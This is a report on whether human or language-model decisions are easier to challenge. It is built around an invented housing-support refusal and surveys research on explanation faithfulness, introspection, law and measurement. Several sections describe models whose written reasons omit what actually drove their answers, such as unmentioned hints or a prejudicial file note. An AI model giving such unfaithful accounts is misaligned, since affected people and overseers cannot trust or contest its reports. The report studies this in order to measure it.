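# Is Human Reasoning More Contestable Than Model Reasoning?

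## Which decisions and which explanations are being compared?

Contestability is the degree to which a person affected by a decision can show that it is wrong and have it corrected. People have long contested the decisions of officials, lenders, doctors and judges, and they now also face decisions that involve a language model. A language model, or "model", is an AI system that produces text, and an organisation can ask it to decide a case and give reasons. Psychologists study how well people know why they chose as they did. Computer scientists study whether the reasons a model writes match the computation behind its answer. To use the same terms for both people and models, this report calls the person or model that makes a decision the "decider" and the person it affects the "decision subject".

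### One refusal, two deciders

In an invented case, a council pays housing support to residents with savings below £6,000. Under its rules, some money does not count as savings, including back payments of disability benefit. Nadia applies, and her bank statement shows £7,400. Her file also contains a note that the council refused an earlier claim, which under the rules has no bearing on the new one. A caseworker reviews the file and refuses the claim. In a second version, the council gives the same rules and file to a language model, which also refuses the claim. In both versions, Nadia gets the same explanation: "Your savings are above the £6,000 limit. You therefore do not qualify for housing support."

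Nadia might challenge the outcome, the justification or the explanation. The outcome is the refusal itself, the justification is the account of why the refusal is right under the rules, whatever caused it, and the explanation is the account of what caused it. The two sentences could be offered as either a justification or an explanation, and their wording doesn't show which. If they are a justification, they are about the rules and her money, so she can check them against the rulebook and her bank statement. An explanation is instead a claim about what went on in the caseworker's head or in the model's computation, which she can't settle with a bank statement.

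Suppose first that all £7,400 counts, so the refusal is correct and the justification is sound. But suppose also that the caseworker saw the old note, decided Nadia was an opportunist, and would have refused her whatever her savings were. Then the explanation misstates what caused the decision. The model's explanation could be false in the same way if the note made a refusal so likely that the savings figure no longer mattered.

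Now suppose £2,000 of the money is a disability back payment, which is exempt. Only £5,400 counts, so Nadia qualifies. The caseworker overlooked the exemption, compared £7,400 with £6,000, and refused. This time the letter gives the true cause of the refusal, but the decision is wrong.

A decision can also stand when the reason given for it is wrong. Suppose the £2,000 is still exempt, but Nadia moved out of the district last month and no longer qualifies as a resident. If she disproved the stated reason, she would get a corrected explanation, but she would still be refused the money.

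Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, use a refused loan to distinguish explanation from justification. The bank explains the refusal by reporting that missed payments raised the applicant's estimated risk of default, and justifies it by citing the 45% ceiling on debt relative to income in its credit policy and the regulation behind that ceiling. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) maps these two terms onto a legal distinction between how a decision arose and why it holds. For Tajouri and colleagues, though, a justification has to convince the person who receives it. A challenger would be safer taking "justified" to mean right under the rules, since a skilful letter might persuade Nadia to accept a refusal that breaks them.

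Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that understanding why a decision is correct helps people contest it more than seeing the decider's inner workings does. This seems right for a fixed savings limit, because Nadia can win on the exemption without learning what influenced the caseworker. It seems less right where the rules leave room for judgement. If the council paid support in cases of "exceptional hardship", a competent writer could justify either a grant or a refusal from the same file, and the influence of the old note might be the only thing wrong with the decision.

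### How a model reaches an answer

A language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates the probability of each possible next token. Argonne National Laboratory's *LLM Introduction* (2026) gives the example "The cat sat on the", where "mat" has a probability of 0.41, "floor" 0.19 and "sofa" 0.11. The system picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

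Models acquire this ability in pre-training, when they learn to predict the next word, as CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* explains. A plausible continuation may be unhelpful or inaccurate, so developers train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. IEEE's *Large language models* describes this later training as the step that shapes a model toward preferred behaviour.

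In Nadia's case, the text consists of the rules, her file and an instruction to decide. When the model reaches the decision, it assigns one probability to "refuse" and another to "grant". Anything in the text can shift these probabilities, the old note as well as the bank statement. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that identical inputs can also yield different answers on different runs, with different explanations attached.

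Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, works out that 5² + 12² = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. In Nadia's case, the chain might read "savings £7,400, limit £6,000, no exempt sums found, refuse". The model calculates each new token from the text so far, including the chain, so the chain can help produce the answer.

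But a chain of thought doesn't record the calculation behind each token. Barez and colleagues describe that calculation as running along many routes at once. Given 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer as a fact, place it in the eight times table and compute the division, while the written chain shows only one sequence of steps. A chain of thought can therefore be part of how the model reaches its answer and still leave out much of what mattered.

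A self-explanation is what a model produces when someone asks it afterwards why it gave an answer. By then the refusal is already in the text, and the model generates a likely reply to the question "why?". It could compose Nadia's two sentences from the rules and the file alone, as could a stranger who had read both. Herrewijnen and colleagues count chains of thought as self-explanations too. For a challenger the difference in timing matters, because a chain of thought comes early enough to be a cause of the decision and a later self-explanation does not. (The same goes for the caseworker. Notes that she made while working through the file are a different kind of evidence from a letter that she wrote the next morning.)

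### Faithful explanations and sincere mistakes

Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reports the factors that in fact produced the decision. Barez and colleagues break this into four conditions, which are easiest to see in Nadia's letter:

- The stated reason makes a difference. If someone changed the savings figure enough, the decision would change (causal relevance).
- The decision depends on the stated reasoning, and the letter is not a cover for something else, such as the old note (causal dependence).
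- The letter leaves out no important factor (completeness).
- The reasoning meets the proper standards, here the council's rules (soundness).

They require a chain of thought to report only the internal steps that causally affected the outcome. They also waver on soundness, listing it among the necessary conditions while granting that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully. The overlooked exemption is an example of this. For a challenge, soundness fits better under justification, where Nadia can test it without a theory of how the decider works.

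Faithfulness is also separate from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, says that people also mistake prediction for explanation. A colleague might correctly guess all of the caseworker's decisions, and write a fluent reason for each, without knowing what drives them. Wang asks anyone who claims to explain a decision to specify whether they are describing the information the decider used, the rule the decider applied, or a circumstance such as time pressure. "She compared the savings with the limit" and "she was in a hurry" may both be true of the caseworker, but they require different evidence.

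The nearest human counterpart to an unfaithful explanation is confabulation, which means sincerely giving a reason that did not in fact drive one's choice. Neuropsychologists describe it in patients with certain brain lesions, and Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, stresses that these patients are not lying, since they believe what they say. If the old note decided Nadia's claim and the caseworker honestly thinks that the savings did, she confabulates. If she knows about the note's influence and hides it, she lies. Nadia receives the same letter in both cases. (Writers on AI often use "confabulation" for any fluent falsehood from a model, as IEEE does. A model that invents a savings limit confabulates in that broad sense, although nobody asked it for its reasons.)

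So the two ideas are similar but not the same. Confabulation requires sincerity, and it is unclear what sincerity would mean in a model. Chacón Sartori claims only a "structural analog". Faithfulness can be judged without settling that question, because it depends only on whether the explanation reports the causes.

The evidence available about each decision also differs. An engineer can take the model that refused Nadia and rerun her case a hundred times with the note in her file and a hundred times without it. This is a counterfactual test, which changes one fact of a case to see whether the decision changes. Nobody can do the same with the caseworker, because she remembers Nadia. An investigator could give similar files to her colleagues, or slip a disguised copy into her own pile months later, but would learn more about caseworkers' habits than about this refusal. Researchers can also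 record and alter the values inside a model as it runs, but Barez and colleagues observe that we may not inspect people's thoughts at will, for legal and moral reasons.

A model can be opened, but it contains numbers, not a list of reasons. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different things. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, so if the result changes when the model is rerun without the note, that might reflect the edit more than what the note said. The council or its supplier holds the system, so Nadia does not get to inspect it herself, and *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that developers and the organisations that use their systems may hide the workings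 to protect commercial interests.

We tend to believe the caseworker about her reasons because we assume that she has introspection, a way of learning about her own mental states that outside observers lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger: you know that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour. Whether a model could have anything similar depends partly on the definition. Comşa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), accept any accurate report that the internal state helped to cause. Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), find this too loose. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person wakes, looks at the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever helped to cause the report, but anyone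 in the room could have made the same report by reading the thermometer. They therefore require a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

Their stricter test is the useful one for Nadia, and people can fail it too. A caseworker who works out why she refused by rereading the file is doing the equivalent of looking at the thermometer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes access to a present internal state from knowledge of how one would generally respond. "I always refuse people over the limit" is knowledge of the second kind, and it may be accurate without showing what happened in Nadia's case.

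### Transparent people, or two black boxes

People commonly assume that a caseworker is easier to challenge than an automated system because she can say why she refused. In Tajouri and colleagues' careful version of this view, people who make good decisions can often also account for them, while automated systems often perform well without anyone fully understanding how.

Others counter that people are black boxes too. Simply Statistics' *The Machines Learn But We Don’t* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who said at an event in Sydney that people decide first and that when someone asks, "they generate an explanation and that may not be the true explanation". Response-ability quotes a psychologist who was "flabbergasted" that anyone calls algorithms opaque and people transparent.

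There is a position between these. *Conceptualising Contestability* grants that human decisions are opaque, and adds that people have put much effort into understanding how those decisions go wrong and into building systems to cope. On this view the caseworker's advantage, if she has one, lies less in her self-knowledge than in the file, the supervisor and whatever appeal the law allows. A council could put much of that around a model as well. (Whether it should hold the model to a stricter standard than the caseworker is something philosophers dispute.)

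The comparison may well have different results on different measures. The caseworker and the model might both give reasons that poorly match the real causes of their decisions. But getting the £2,000 exemption recognised hardly depends on that match. It depends on whether the decider, or someone above the decider, accepts a sound objection and rejects a bad one. And if the problem is the old note, which neither letter mentions, Nadia's best hope may be a decider that someone else can rerun without it.

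## What does a person need in order to contest a decision?

Nadia could object to the refusal on the ground that £2,000 of her savings is exempt, or that the note about her earlier claim swayed the decider. How far she can pursue either one depends on what she can find out, who will consider her objection and what that person can do about it. Writers disagree about how much of this belongs in the definition of contestability.

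### Narrow and broad definitions

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability narrowly, as giving the decision subject information that would support a demand to revoke the decision. ("Revoke" here also covers a review, a correction or a rerun.) They have in mind a layperson who has received one unfavourable decision from an organisation that may prefer her not to find the mistake. Under their "triggering standard", her information must show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. An "overturn standard" would require enough evidence to reverse the decision. A letter awarding Nadia £2,000 in disability back pay would probably meet the triggering standard, but to win she might also have to show that the £2,000 is still part of the £7,400.

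On this definition, the information doesn't have to be an explanation. If the council told Nadia that its model was barely more confident in refusing her claim than in granting it, she would have a reason to ask for a second look, even though she would learn nothing about why it refused.

Contesting a decision is different from seeking recourse, where a person accepts the decision and changes her circumstances to get a better one next time. Nadia would be seeking recourse if she paid off £1,500 of rent arrears, bringing her balance down to £5,900, and reapplied. If she instead argues that only £5,400 ever counted, she is contesting the refusal, and if the back payment is exempt, she never needed to reduce her savings.

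Both routes can start from a counterfactual explanation, which states how the outcome would have changed if some fact had been different. For recourse, that fact must be one Nadia can change, such as her balance. A challenge often needs facts that should never have counted, and Huang and Grote observe that these tend to be things people cannot change, such as race or age. If Nadia is told, "Without the note on your file, we would have granted your claim," she can't use this for recourse because she can't undo the earlier refusal, but it would give her excellent grounds for a challenge.

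An organisation that picks which counterfactual to disclose can pick a harmless one. Disclosing them all takes a lot of work, because improper factors can act in combination. Huang and Grote describe a job applicant whom a model would still reject if only her race or only her sex were different, but would interview if she were a white man. Someone who checked race and sex separately would miss this. With ten suspect facts, each with one alternative value, there are 1,023 combinations to check. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting the people affected by a decision choose their own what-if questions, with expert help. The number of questions would have to be limited, since enough answers can let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information.

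Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate contest from recourse in the same way, then formally define what makes a decision wrong. Their main example is a loan. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The "normatively correct" decision equals y. The bank can't observe y in advance, so it relies on her features x, such as income and debts. If p(x) is the true probability of repayment given those features, the "epistemically correct" decision is to lend when p(x) > τ, where the threshold τ reflects how much risk the bank accepts. The actual decision uses the model's estimate of p and the bank's record of x, and either can be wrong. The applicant can contest on normative grounds if the actual decision differs from y, and on epistemic grounds if it differs from what her true features warrant.

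Suppose the bank lends only when the predicted probability of repayment is above 0.8. The applicant's true features give a probability of 0.85, but her file includes a stranger's debt, so the model predicts 0.7. The refusal is epistemically wrong, and she can contest it by correcting the file. If she would have lost her job and defaulted, the refusal is still normatively correct, though nobody could have known that at the time.

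Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should make a decider back down by its own standards. One is an incorrect feature value, like the stranger's debt, or the £7,400 that the council should have counted as £5,400. Another is overruling evidence, which the decider never considered. For instance, a student whom a professor accuses of cheating might produce dated drafts of her essay. The last is what they call predictive multiplicity. Suppose a bank could have used any of ten equally good models, and seven would refuse the applicant while three would lend. Only one answer can be right, so at least three of the ten are wrong about her. If the bank picked its model at random, there is at least a 30% chance that it picked a wrong one. The same arithmetic works for ten caseworkers, or for ten runs of one language model on the same file. (Agreement proves much less, since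 all ten could overlook the exemption.)

They are less impressed by the standard tools for explaining models. Suppose a tool shows that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chance of approval. That looks like a mistake, and the model may well misjudge someone with similar features, but the decision to refuse her could still be correct. They conclude that such explanations can't justify a reversal. This conflicts with Huang and Grote less than it might seem, because a suspicious explanation could be too weak to justify overturning a decision but strong enough to justify reviewing it.

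*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) defines a contestable AI system much more broadly, as one that is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, including while developers are designing it. Under this definition, residents could have objected to feeding old refusal notes into the council's system before it decided any claims. This would help people in Nadia's position, who may never discover that a note influenced their case. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) also includes influence over future decisions in its definition.

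The broad definition is awkward for comparing people with models, though. If contestability means openness to human intervention, the caseworker's decision has an advantage simply because she is human, and a model that reliably corrected another model's mistakes would not make those decisions any more contestable. It is fairer to ask whether the decision subject can get an error corrected, whoever or whatever corrects it. Preventing errors at the design stage is also valuable, but it is different from correcting Nadia's refusal.

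Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer proposed in 2021 that people contest decisions by appealing to norms, and that the decision-maker answers with a justification. Freiesleben and colleagues find the idea sound but the technical framework hard to implement, because it needs a complete logical specification of the norms and a ranking of how strong different arguments are. Alfrink and colleagues, drawing on the same work, say that decision subjects should hear why a decision is considered good as well as how it was made. Otherwise, a system can end up producing its own norms. If the council defended the refusal by saying "our model usually refuses people like you", it would be treating what the model usually does as the rule. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, similarly argue that people need to know the purpose and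 norms behind a system as well as how it works.

In 2019 the Australian government consulted on an AI ethics framework that included contestability as a principle. *Conceptualising Contestability* analyses the 65 submissions that discussed it. Contributors disagreed about whether contestability matters in itself or only as a means to other goals, such as accountability. But most proposed procedures that people already use to contest human decisions, such as an internal review followed by an ombudsman, regulator or court. National Australia Bank wanted accountability to apply consistently to human and AI decisions, and warned that human reviewers can introduce bias and produce results that nobody can reproduce. Another contributor thought everyone has a right to have a person make the final decision. Most submissions came from companies and academics, so they are weak evidence of what people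 in Nadia's position want.

### Six conditions for a successful challenge

These accounts suggest that a person affected by a decision needs notice of it, access to its grounds, a standard to argue from, a decider or reviewer who responds to argument, some independence in the review, and a remedy.

Notice means knowing that a decision has been made and that it can be challenged. Nadia learns from her letter that she was refused, but not whether she can appeal. This is a common failing. *Conceptualising Contestability* cites reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that US states using algorithms had failed to tell people about decisions or had given them too little information about how to appeal. It also cites Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, in which many of the 230 who had appealed against content moderation had trouble doing so, often because they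 got no instructions or no reply. It makes little difference here whether a person or a model decides, since the organisation writes the letter.

Nadia also needs access to the grounds, meaning the facts and rules that count against her. The council told her in its letter that her savings exceed £6,000, but not what figure it used or which sums it left out. If she knew the figure was £7,400, she could spot the missing exemption herself. Huang and Grote make this point about a mortgage applicant whose recorded debt-to-income ratio is wrong. The bank could generate counterfactuals until one happened to expose the error, but it would do better to show the applicant the record and ask whether it is correct. The old note is a harder case, because Nadia could see from her file that the note was there, but not whether it made any difference.

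The standard Nadia can argue from is the council's rulebook, where she can point to the line that exempts disability back payments. Under a vague test such as "exceptional hardship", she would have less to argue from, and past decisions in similar cases might be her best guide. The model may have one advantage here. If it missed the exemption because the council left that rule out of its instructions, someone could find the omission by reading them, whereas a caseworker's habit of skipping the exemptions page may not be written down anywhere.

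None of this helps unless someone accepts sound objections and rejects bad ones. Alfrink and colleagues stress that reviewers need both the authority and the ability to change a decision. A supervisor who may only check that the caseworker filled in every box has neither. Freiesleben and colleagues contrast a professor, who can take a student's drafts into account, with a predictive model, which uses only a fixed set of features. That contrast is weaker for a language model, because someone can add Nadia's award letter to its input. Claudio Sarra, a legal scholar whom Alfrink and colleagues cite, argued in 2020 that no fully automated process can handle a challenge, because computation can answer "how" but not "why". A language model can at least produce an argument from the rulebook for why Nadia qualifies. We would have to test both the model and the supervisor to learn whether good arguments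 sway them more than bad ones.

An independent review matters most when the original decision-maker is likely to repeat the mistake. If the caseworker forgot the exemption, she may need only a reminder. But if the note prejudiced her, she is a poor choice to reconsider the claim, and so is a colleague who reads the note first. Rerunning the same model on the same file isn't an independent review either. Alfrink and colleagues describe an arrangement where a second automated system, outside the organisation, checks each decision and any disagreement goes to a human reviewer. A simpler safeguard against the note's influence is to remove it before a person or model reviews the file again.

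Finally, a person needs a remedy. Nadia wants the support, with the missed payments backdated, and an apology with a better-worded letter wouldn't replace that. Several Australian submissions made the same point, and the Law Council of Australia doubted that decisions could be properly contestable without enforceability. A remedy might also have to cover people who didn't complain. If the model misread the exemption for Nadia, it may have done so for hundreds of others, most of whom won't appeal.

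### When does the explanation have to be faithful?

Nadia doesn't need an explanation of how the decision was reached to contest the missed exemption, which she can prove from the rulebook and her bank statement. A justification is enough because it gives her something to refute. Moreira and colleagues write that without explainability "contestation becomes arbitrary", which is too strong for a case like this one.

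The note is different because her complaint is that it affected the outcome. She needs evidence of this from either a faithful explanation or a counterfactual test.

Where the rules settle the answer, a reviewer can also take the file without the note and apply the rules afresh. Nadia then gets the right result whether or not the note influenced the first decision.

A fresh decision isn't always available, however. Some reviewers can only consider whether the original decision was lawful, and some claims, such as those for compensation for discrimination, depend on why the decider acted. A fresh decision also settles less under a discretionary test such as "exceptional hardship". In these cases the true reasons matter, and so does whether the law lets Nadia find them out.

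### What the law asks of automated deciders

Suppose Nadia's council is in an EU country and the model decides her claim on its own. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or if the person consents, but it must then offer at least human intervention, a chance to express her point of view and a way to contest the decision. A benefits office would more likely rely on a third exception, which applies when a law authorises the automated decision. That law must itself contain suitable safeguards.

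The word "solely" could have left a large loophole, since an organisation might add a person who approves whatever the system recommends. The EU Court of Justice narrowed it in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which concerned a German credit-scoring company. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the court treated the credit score itself as an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract.

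The right to an explanation comes from Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in February 2025, after an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of his personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. It may be appropriate to tell him how far different data would have changed the result. If the company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

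"Actually applied" requires something close to a faithful explanation. If Nadia's council had to meet this standard, citing the savings limit would not be enough when the note had driven the refusal. The model's own explanation, written afterwards, might not be enough either, unless the council had some evidence that it was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues go further, arguing that the GDPR already gives people a right to put what-if questions to a model and to learn whether equally good models disagree about them. The court has not adopted this reading.

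The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Under Article 86 (reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*), a person can ask what role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects her, and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of the system, so it can apply when a caseworker follows a model's recommendation. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it entitles Nadia to an explanation but not to a new decision.

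It is less clear whether she could use it today. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards for high-risk systems were running late. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not listed as an exception, so the right is formally in force. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are listed as exceptions. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, which include those governing access to essential services. A council could argue that until then no such system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. Nadia could reply that the legislators postponed other provisions but not this one, though she would be unwise to rely on winning that argument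 before December 2027.

### What the law asks of human deciders

If the caseworker decides without any automated system, Article 15 still lets Nadia request the personal data the council holds about her, which should include the note. It doesn't entitle her to the "logic involved" in the caseworker's thinking. Any duty to give reasons comes from administrative law, and it varies. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. English common law imposes no general duty, although judges require reasons in many situations and statutes often do too.

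American law has an unusually close parallel to Nadia's case. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court considered people in New York City whose welfare payments officials had stopped without a prior hearing. It held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled them to a hearing before the payments ended. They had to receive timely notice with reasons, and a chance to present evidence and arguments in person and to question adverse witnesses. The decider had to be impartial, to rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and to state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it. (Nadia is applying for support, not losing it, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether applicants have the same protection.)

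This covers most of the six conditions, whether a person or a machine proposed to stop the payments. The statement of reasons also serves faithfulness, since it is meant to show that the decider relied only on the evidence. But American courts have made it hard to check whether the statement is true.

The leading case is United States v. Morgan (1941). Businesses at the Kansas City stockyards challenged an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that limited their charges. A lower court let them question the Secretary at length about how he reached his decision, including how he studied the record and whom he consulted. The Supreme Court said this should never have happened, because judges can't be questioned in this way and it thought administrators deserved the same respect. In Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe (1971), the Court allowed exceptions, mainly where there is a strong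 showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Under these rulings, Nadia would probably need substantial evidence that the caseworker was prejudiced before she could question her about it.

Jurors have even stronger protection. They usually announce a verdict without reasons. If someone challenges the verdict, Federal Rule of Evidence 606(b) bars jurors from testifying about their deliberations or anyone's mental processes in reaching it, so the challenger can't use their testimony to show that a juror misunderstood the evidence. Jurors may testify that outside information or pressure reached the jury, or that somebody entered the wrong verdict on the form. In Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado (2017), the Supreme Court added an exception for clear statements that a juror relied on racial stereotypes or hostility to convict.

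There are sensible reasons for this protection, which lets jurors speak freely, keeps the losing side from harassing them and stops every verdict from leading to a second trial about the first. It also reflects a choice to look for mistakes in the evidence, the judge's instructions and the stated reasons, which an appeal court can examine without knowing what anyone was thinking.

This comparison calls for caution because the requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" is European, while the rule shielding officials from questions about their reasoning is American. Even so, it runs against the common assumption that human decision-makers can be made to explain themselves. Nadia could have a legal claim to know how an automated system used the note, while an American caseworker could usually decline to say how they used it.

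## How can contestability be measured?

A right to the true reasons would help Nadia little if the decider doesn't know them, and she may not need them if the decider changes the decision in response to a good objection, so comparing the caseworker with the model takes more than one measure. Researchers already use three measures to score explanations: report accuracy, disclosure rate and counterfactual predictability. Two others, discrimination between objections and correction rate, score what happens to the decisions themselves. They are new to this comparison but built from familiar parts. All the figures for Nadia's council below are invented.

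### Report accuracy

Suppose the council also makes hardship grants, and the caseworker weighs up each applicant's rent arrears, income and household size. The attribute weight of a feature is how much it counts in her choices. We can ask her for her weights. We can also take a long run of her decisions and calculate which weights would best reproduce them. Then:

report accuracy = correlation between reported weights and fitted weights

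A score of 1 means that the two sets of weights have a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

Psychologists were arguing about this comparison by the 1970s. In *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, John and Edwards (1978) disputed the view that people's stated weights are usually poor, which they traced to a 1971 paper by Slovic and Lichtenstein. In one experiment, they taught students to price diamonds by showing them 100 examples with the correct prices. The researchers had written the pricing formula, in which carat counted eight times as much as colour, so they knew what weights the students should report.

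Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did something similar with language models. They trained two models on the choices of 100 fictional characters, each assigned random weights on five attributes. For example, a character called Macbeth chose between condos. They then estimated the weights from the models' new choices and asked the models to report them in separate conversations, so that a model could not infer them from its earlier answers. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied people. They had each participant make 100 choices between options with nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each attribute.

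A correlation ignores scale, so it can overstate how accurately a decider reports the weights behind her choices. Suppose arrears carry 90% of the weight in the caseworker's choices and the other two features carry 5% each, but she reports 40%, 30% and 30%. The correlation is 1, because both lists put arrears first and the other two features level. An applicant who relied on her report would badly misjudge how much each feature mattered. Morris and colleagues also calculate the average gap between reported and fitted weights, which would detect this error.

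The fitted weights can be wrong too, because they depend on an assumption about how people choose. Morris and colleagues found that a plain weighted sum described only 40% of their participants, while the rest took shortcuts. Someone who looks at a single attribute can score close to 1 just by naming it. If applicants with low incomes also tend to have large arrears, very different weights will reproduce the caseworker's decisions almost equally well. John and Edwards found this problem in an earlier experiment.

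People who know their own weights perfectly may still score below 1. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, simulated people who chose between schools by applying their stated weights exactly. The average correlation between stated and fitted weights was only 0.79, because the fitting adds noise. A score of 0.6 in that experiment should therefore be compared with 0.79 rather than 1. It also isn't directly comparable with a 0.6 from the other experiments, because the correlations were calculated differently. Cash and Oppenheimer correlated weights across people, one attribute at a time, whereas Morris and colleagues correlated them across attributes, one person at a time, and Plunkett and colleagues pooled all people and attributes.

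A high score doesn't show where the report came from. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) distinguishes a report that matches the decider's behaviour from one that arises from the process behind it. A caseworker who repeats what everyone in the office says about hardship grants might match her own choices by luck. The score also reflects the caseworker's habits over many decisions, so Nadia can't use it to learn what happened in her own case.

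### Disclosure rate

The old note calls for a different measure. We add the note to files that lack it, see which decisions change, and read the explanations for those:

disclosure rate = changed decisions whose explanation mentions the factor ÷ all changed decisions

If the note turns 50 grants into refusals and 10 of the 50 letters mention it, the disclosure rate is 20%.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula and credits the underlying test to Atanasova and colleagues (2023), who inserted single words into problems. In one of the 2025 paper's examples, a model judges whether a text about an old man sweeping the ground implies that he is outdoors. Adding the word "greyish" to describe a building in the text changed the model's answer from "can't tell" to "yes", but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping. *CRoS* (2026) instead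 adds a hint towards a wrong answer to questions that the model otherwise gets right, and counts the cases where the model adopts the hinted answer. A second model then judges whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

The easiest way to inflate a disclosure rate is to mention everything. Siegel and colleagues prove that a model can score 100% by repeating its whole input, and a caseworker could do the same by listing every document in the file. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) had already asked, for this reason, whether explanations mention influential factors more often than uninfluential ones, in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. If letters disclose 90% of the factors that affected a decision but also mention 90% of those that didn't, the disclosure rate doesn't help a reader tell which factors mattered.

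The result also depends on which cases are in the denominator. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a score that covers all cases and counts a failure only when the decision changes and the explanation omits the reason. Suppose the council tests 1,000 files, the note changes 20 decisions, and no letter mentions the note. The score would be 98%, but the disclosure rate among the 20 changed decisions would be zero.

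Dividing by changed decisions leaves out cases where either of two factors would have been enough to produce the same decision. If Nadia's savings really are too high, and the caseworker would have refused her anyway because of the note, removing the note changes nothing, so her case isn't counted. The test also finds only factors that somebody thought to vary, and a single changed answer from a model may be due to chance.

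Researchers must also decide which text counts as the explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a rate of 87.9% for the models' thinking text and 32.9% for their final answers, over the same cases. Nadia gets the letter, so the rate for final answers is the relevant kind for her. What counts as a mention is also debatable. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning can reflect a hint without naming it, and a program that searches for the hint would miss those cases.

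The disclosure rate is harder to calculate for people, because a caseworker who remembers the file can't decide it afresh without the note. Suppose 100 caseworkers decide a case with the note and 70 refuse, while 100 others decide it without the note and 50 refuse. If the note only counts against the applicant, it caused about 20 of the 70 refusals, but we can't tell which 20. If five of the 70 refusal letters mention the note, between none and all five could belong to those 20 refusals, so the disclosure rate is between zero and about 25%.

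### Counterfactual predictability

A good explanation should help someone work out what the decider would do in a slightly different case. So we give one reader the decision and another reader the decision with its explanation, and ask both about altered cases:

counterfactual predictability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Nadia's letter gives her savings as the reason for the refusal. A reader who believes it will predict that she would get the money if she had £5,500 in savings. If the model would still refuse her because of the note in her file, the letter has misled the reader. Enough cases like this would make the score negative.

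In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing explanations by asking people to edit a case until the model's output changed, according to Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). Hase and Bansal used a similar test, in which people predicted the model's output for cases that had already been edited, first without explanations and then with them. They chose cases so that the model was wrong in half of them, because otherwise participants could do well by simply giving the right answer.

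*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to explanations in ordinary prose and calls it "counterfactual simulatability". If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The score is the share of such expectations that match the model's answers. It has no baseline, so it can be high even when the explanation doesn't help the reader predict those answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the reader's accuracy without the explanation, as in the formula above, and then divides by the largest possible gain. If a reader's accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05 out of a possible 0.20, so the normalised gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25.

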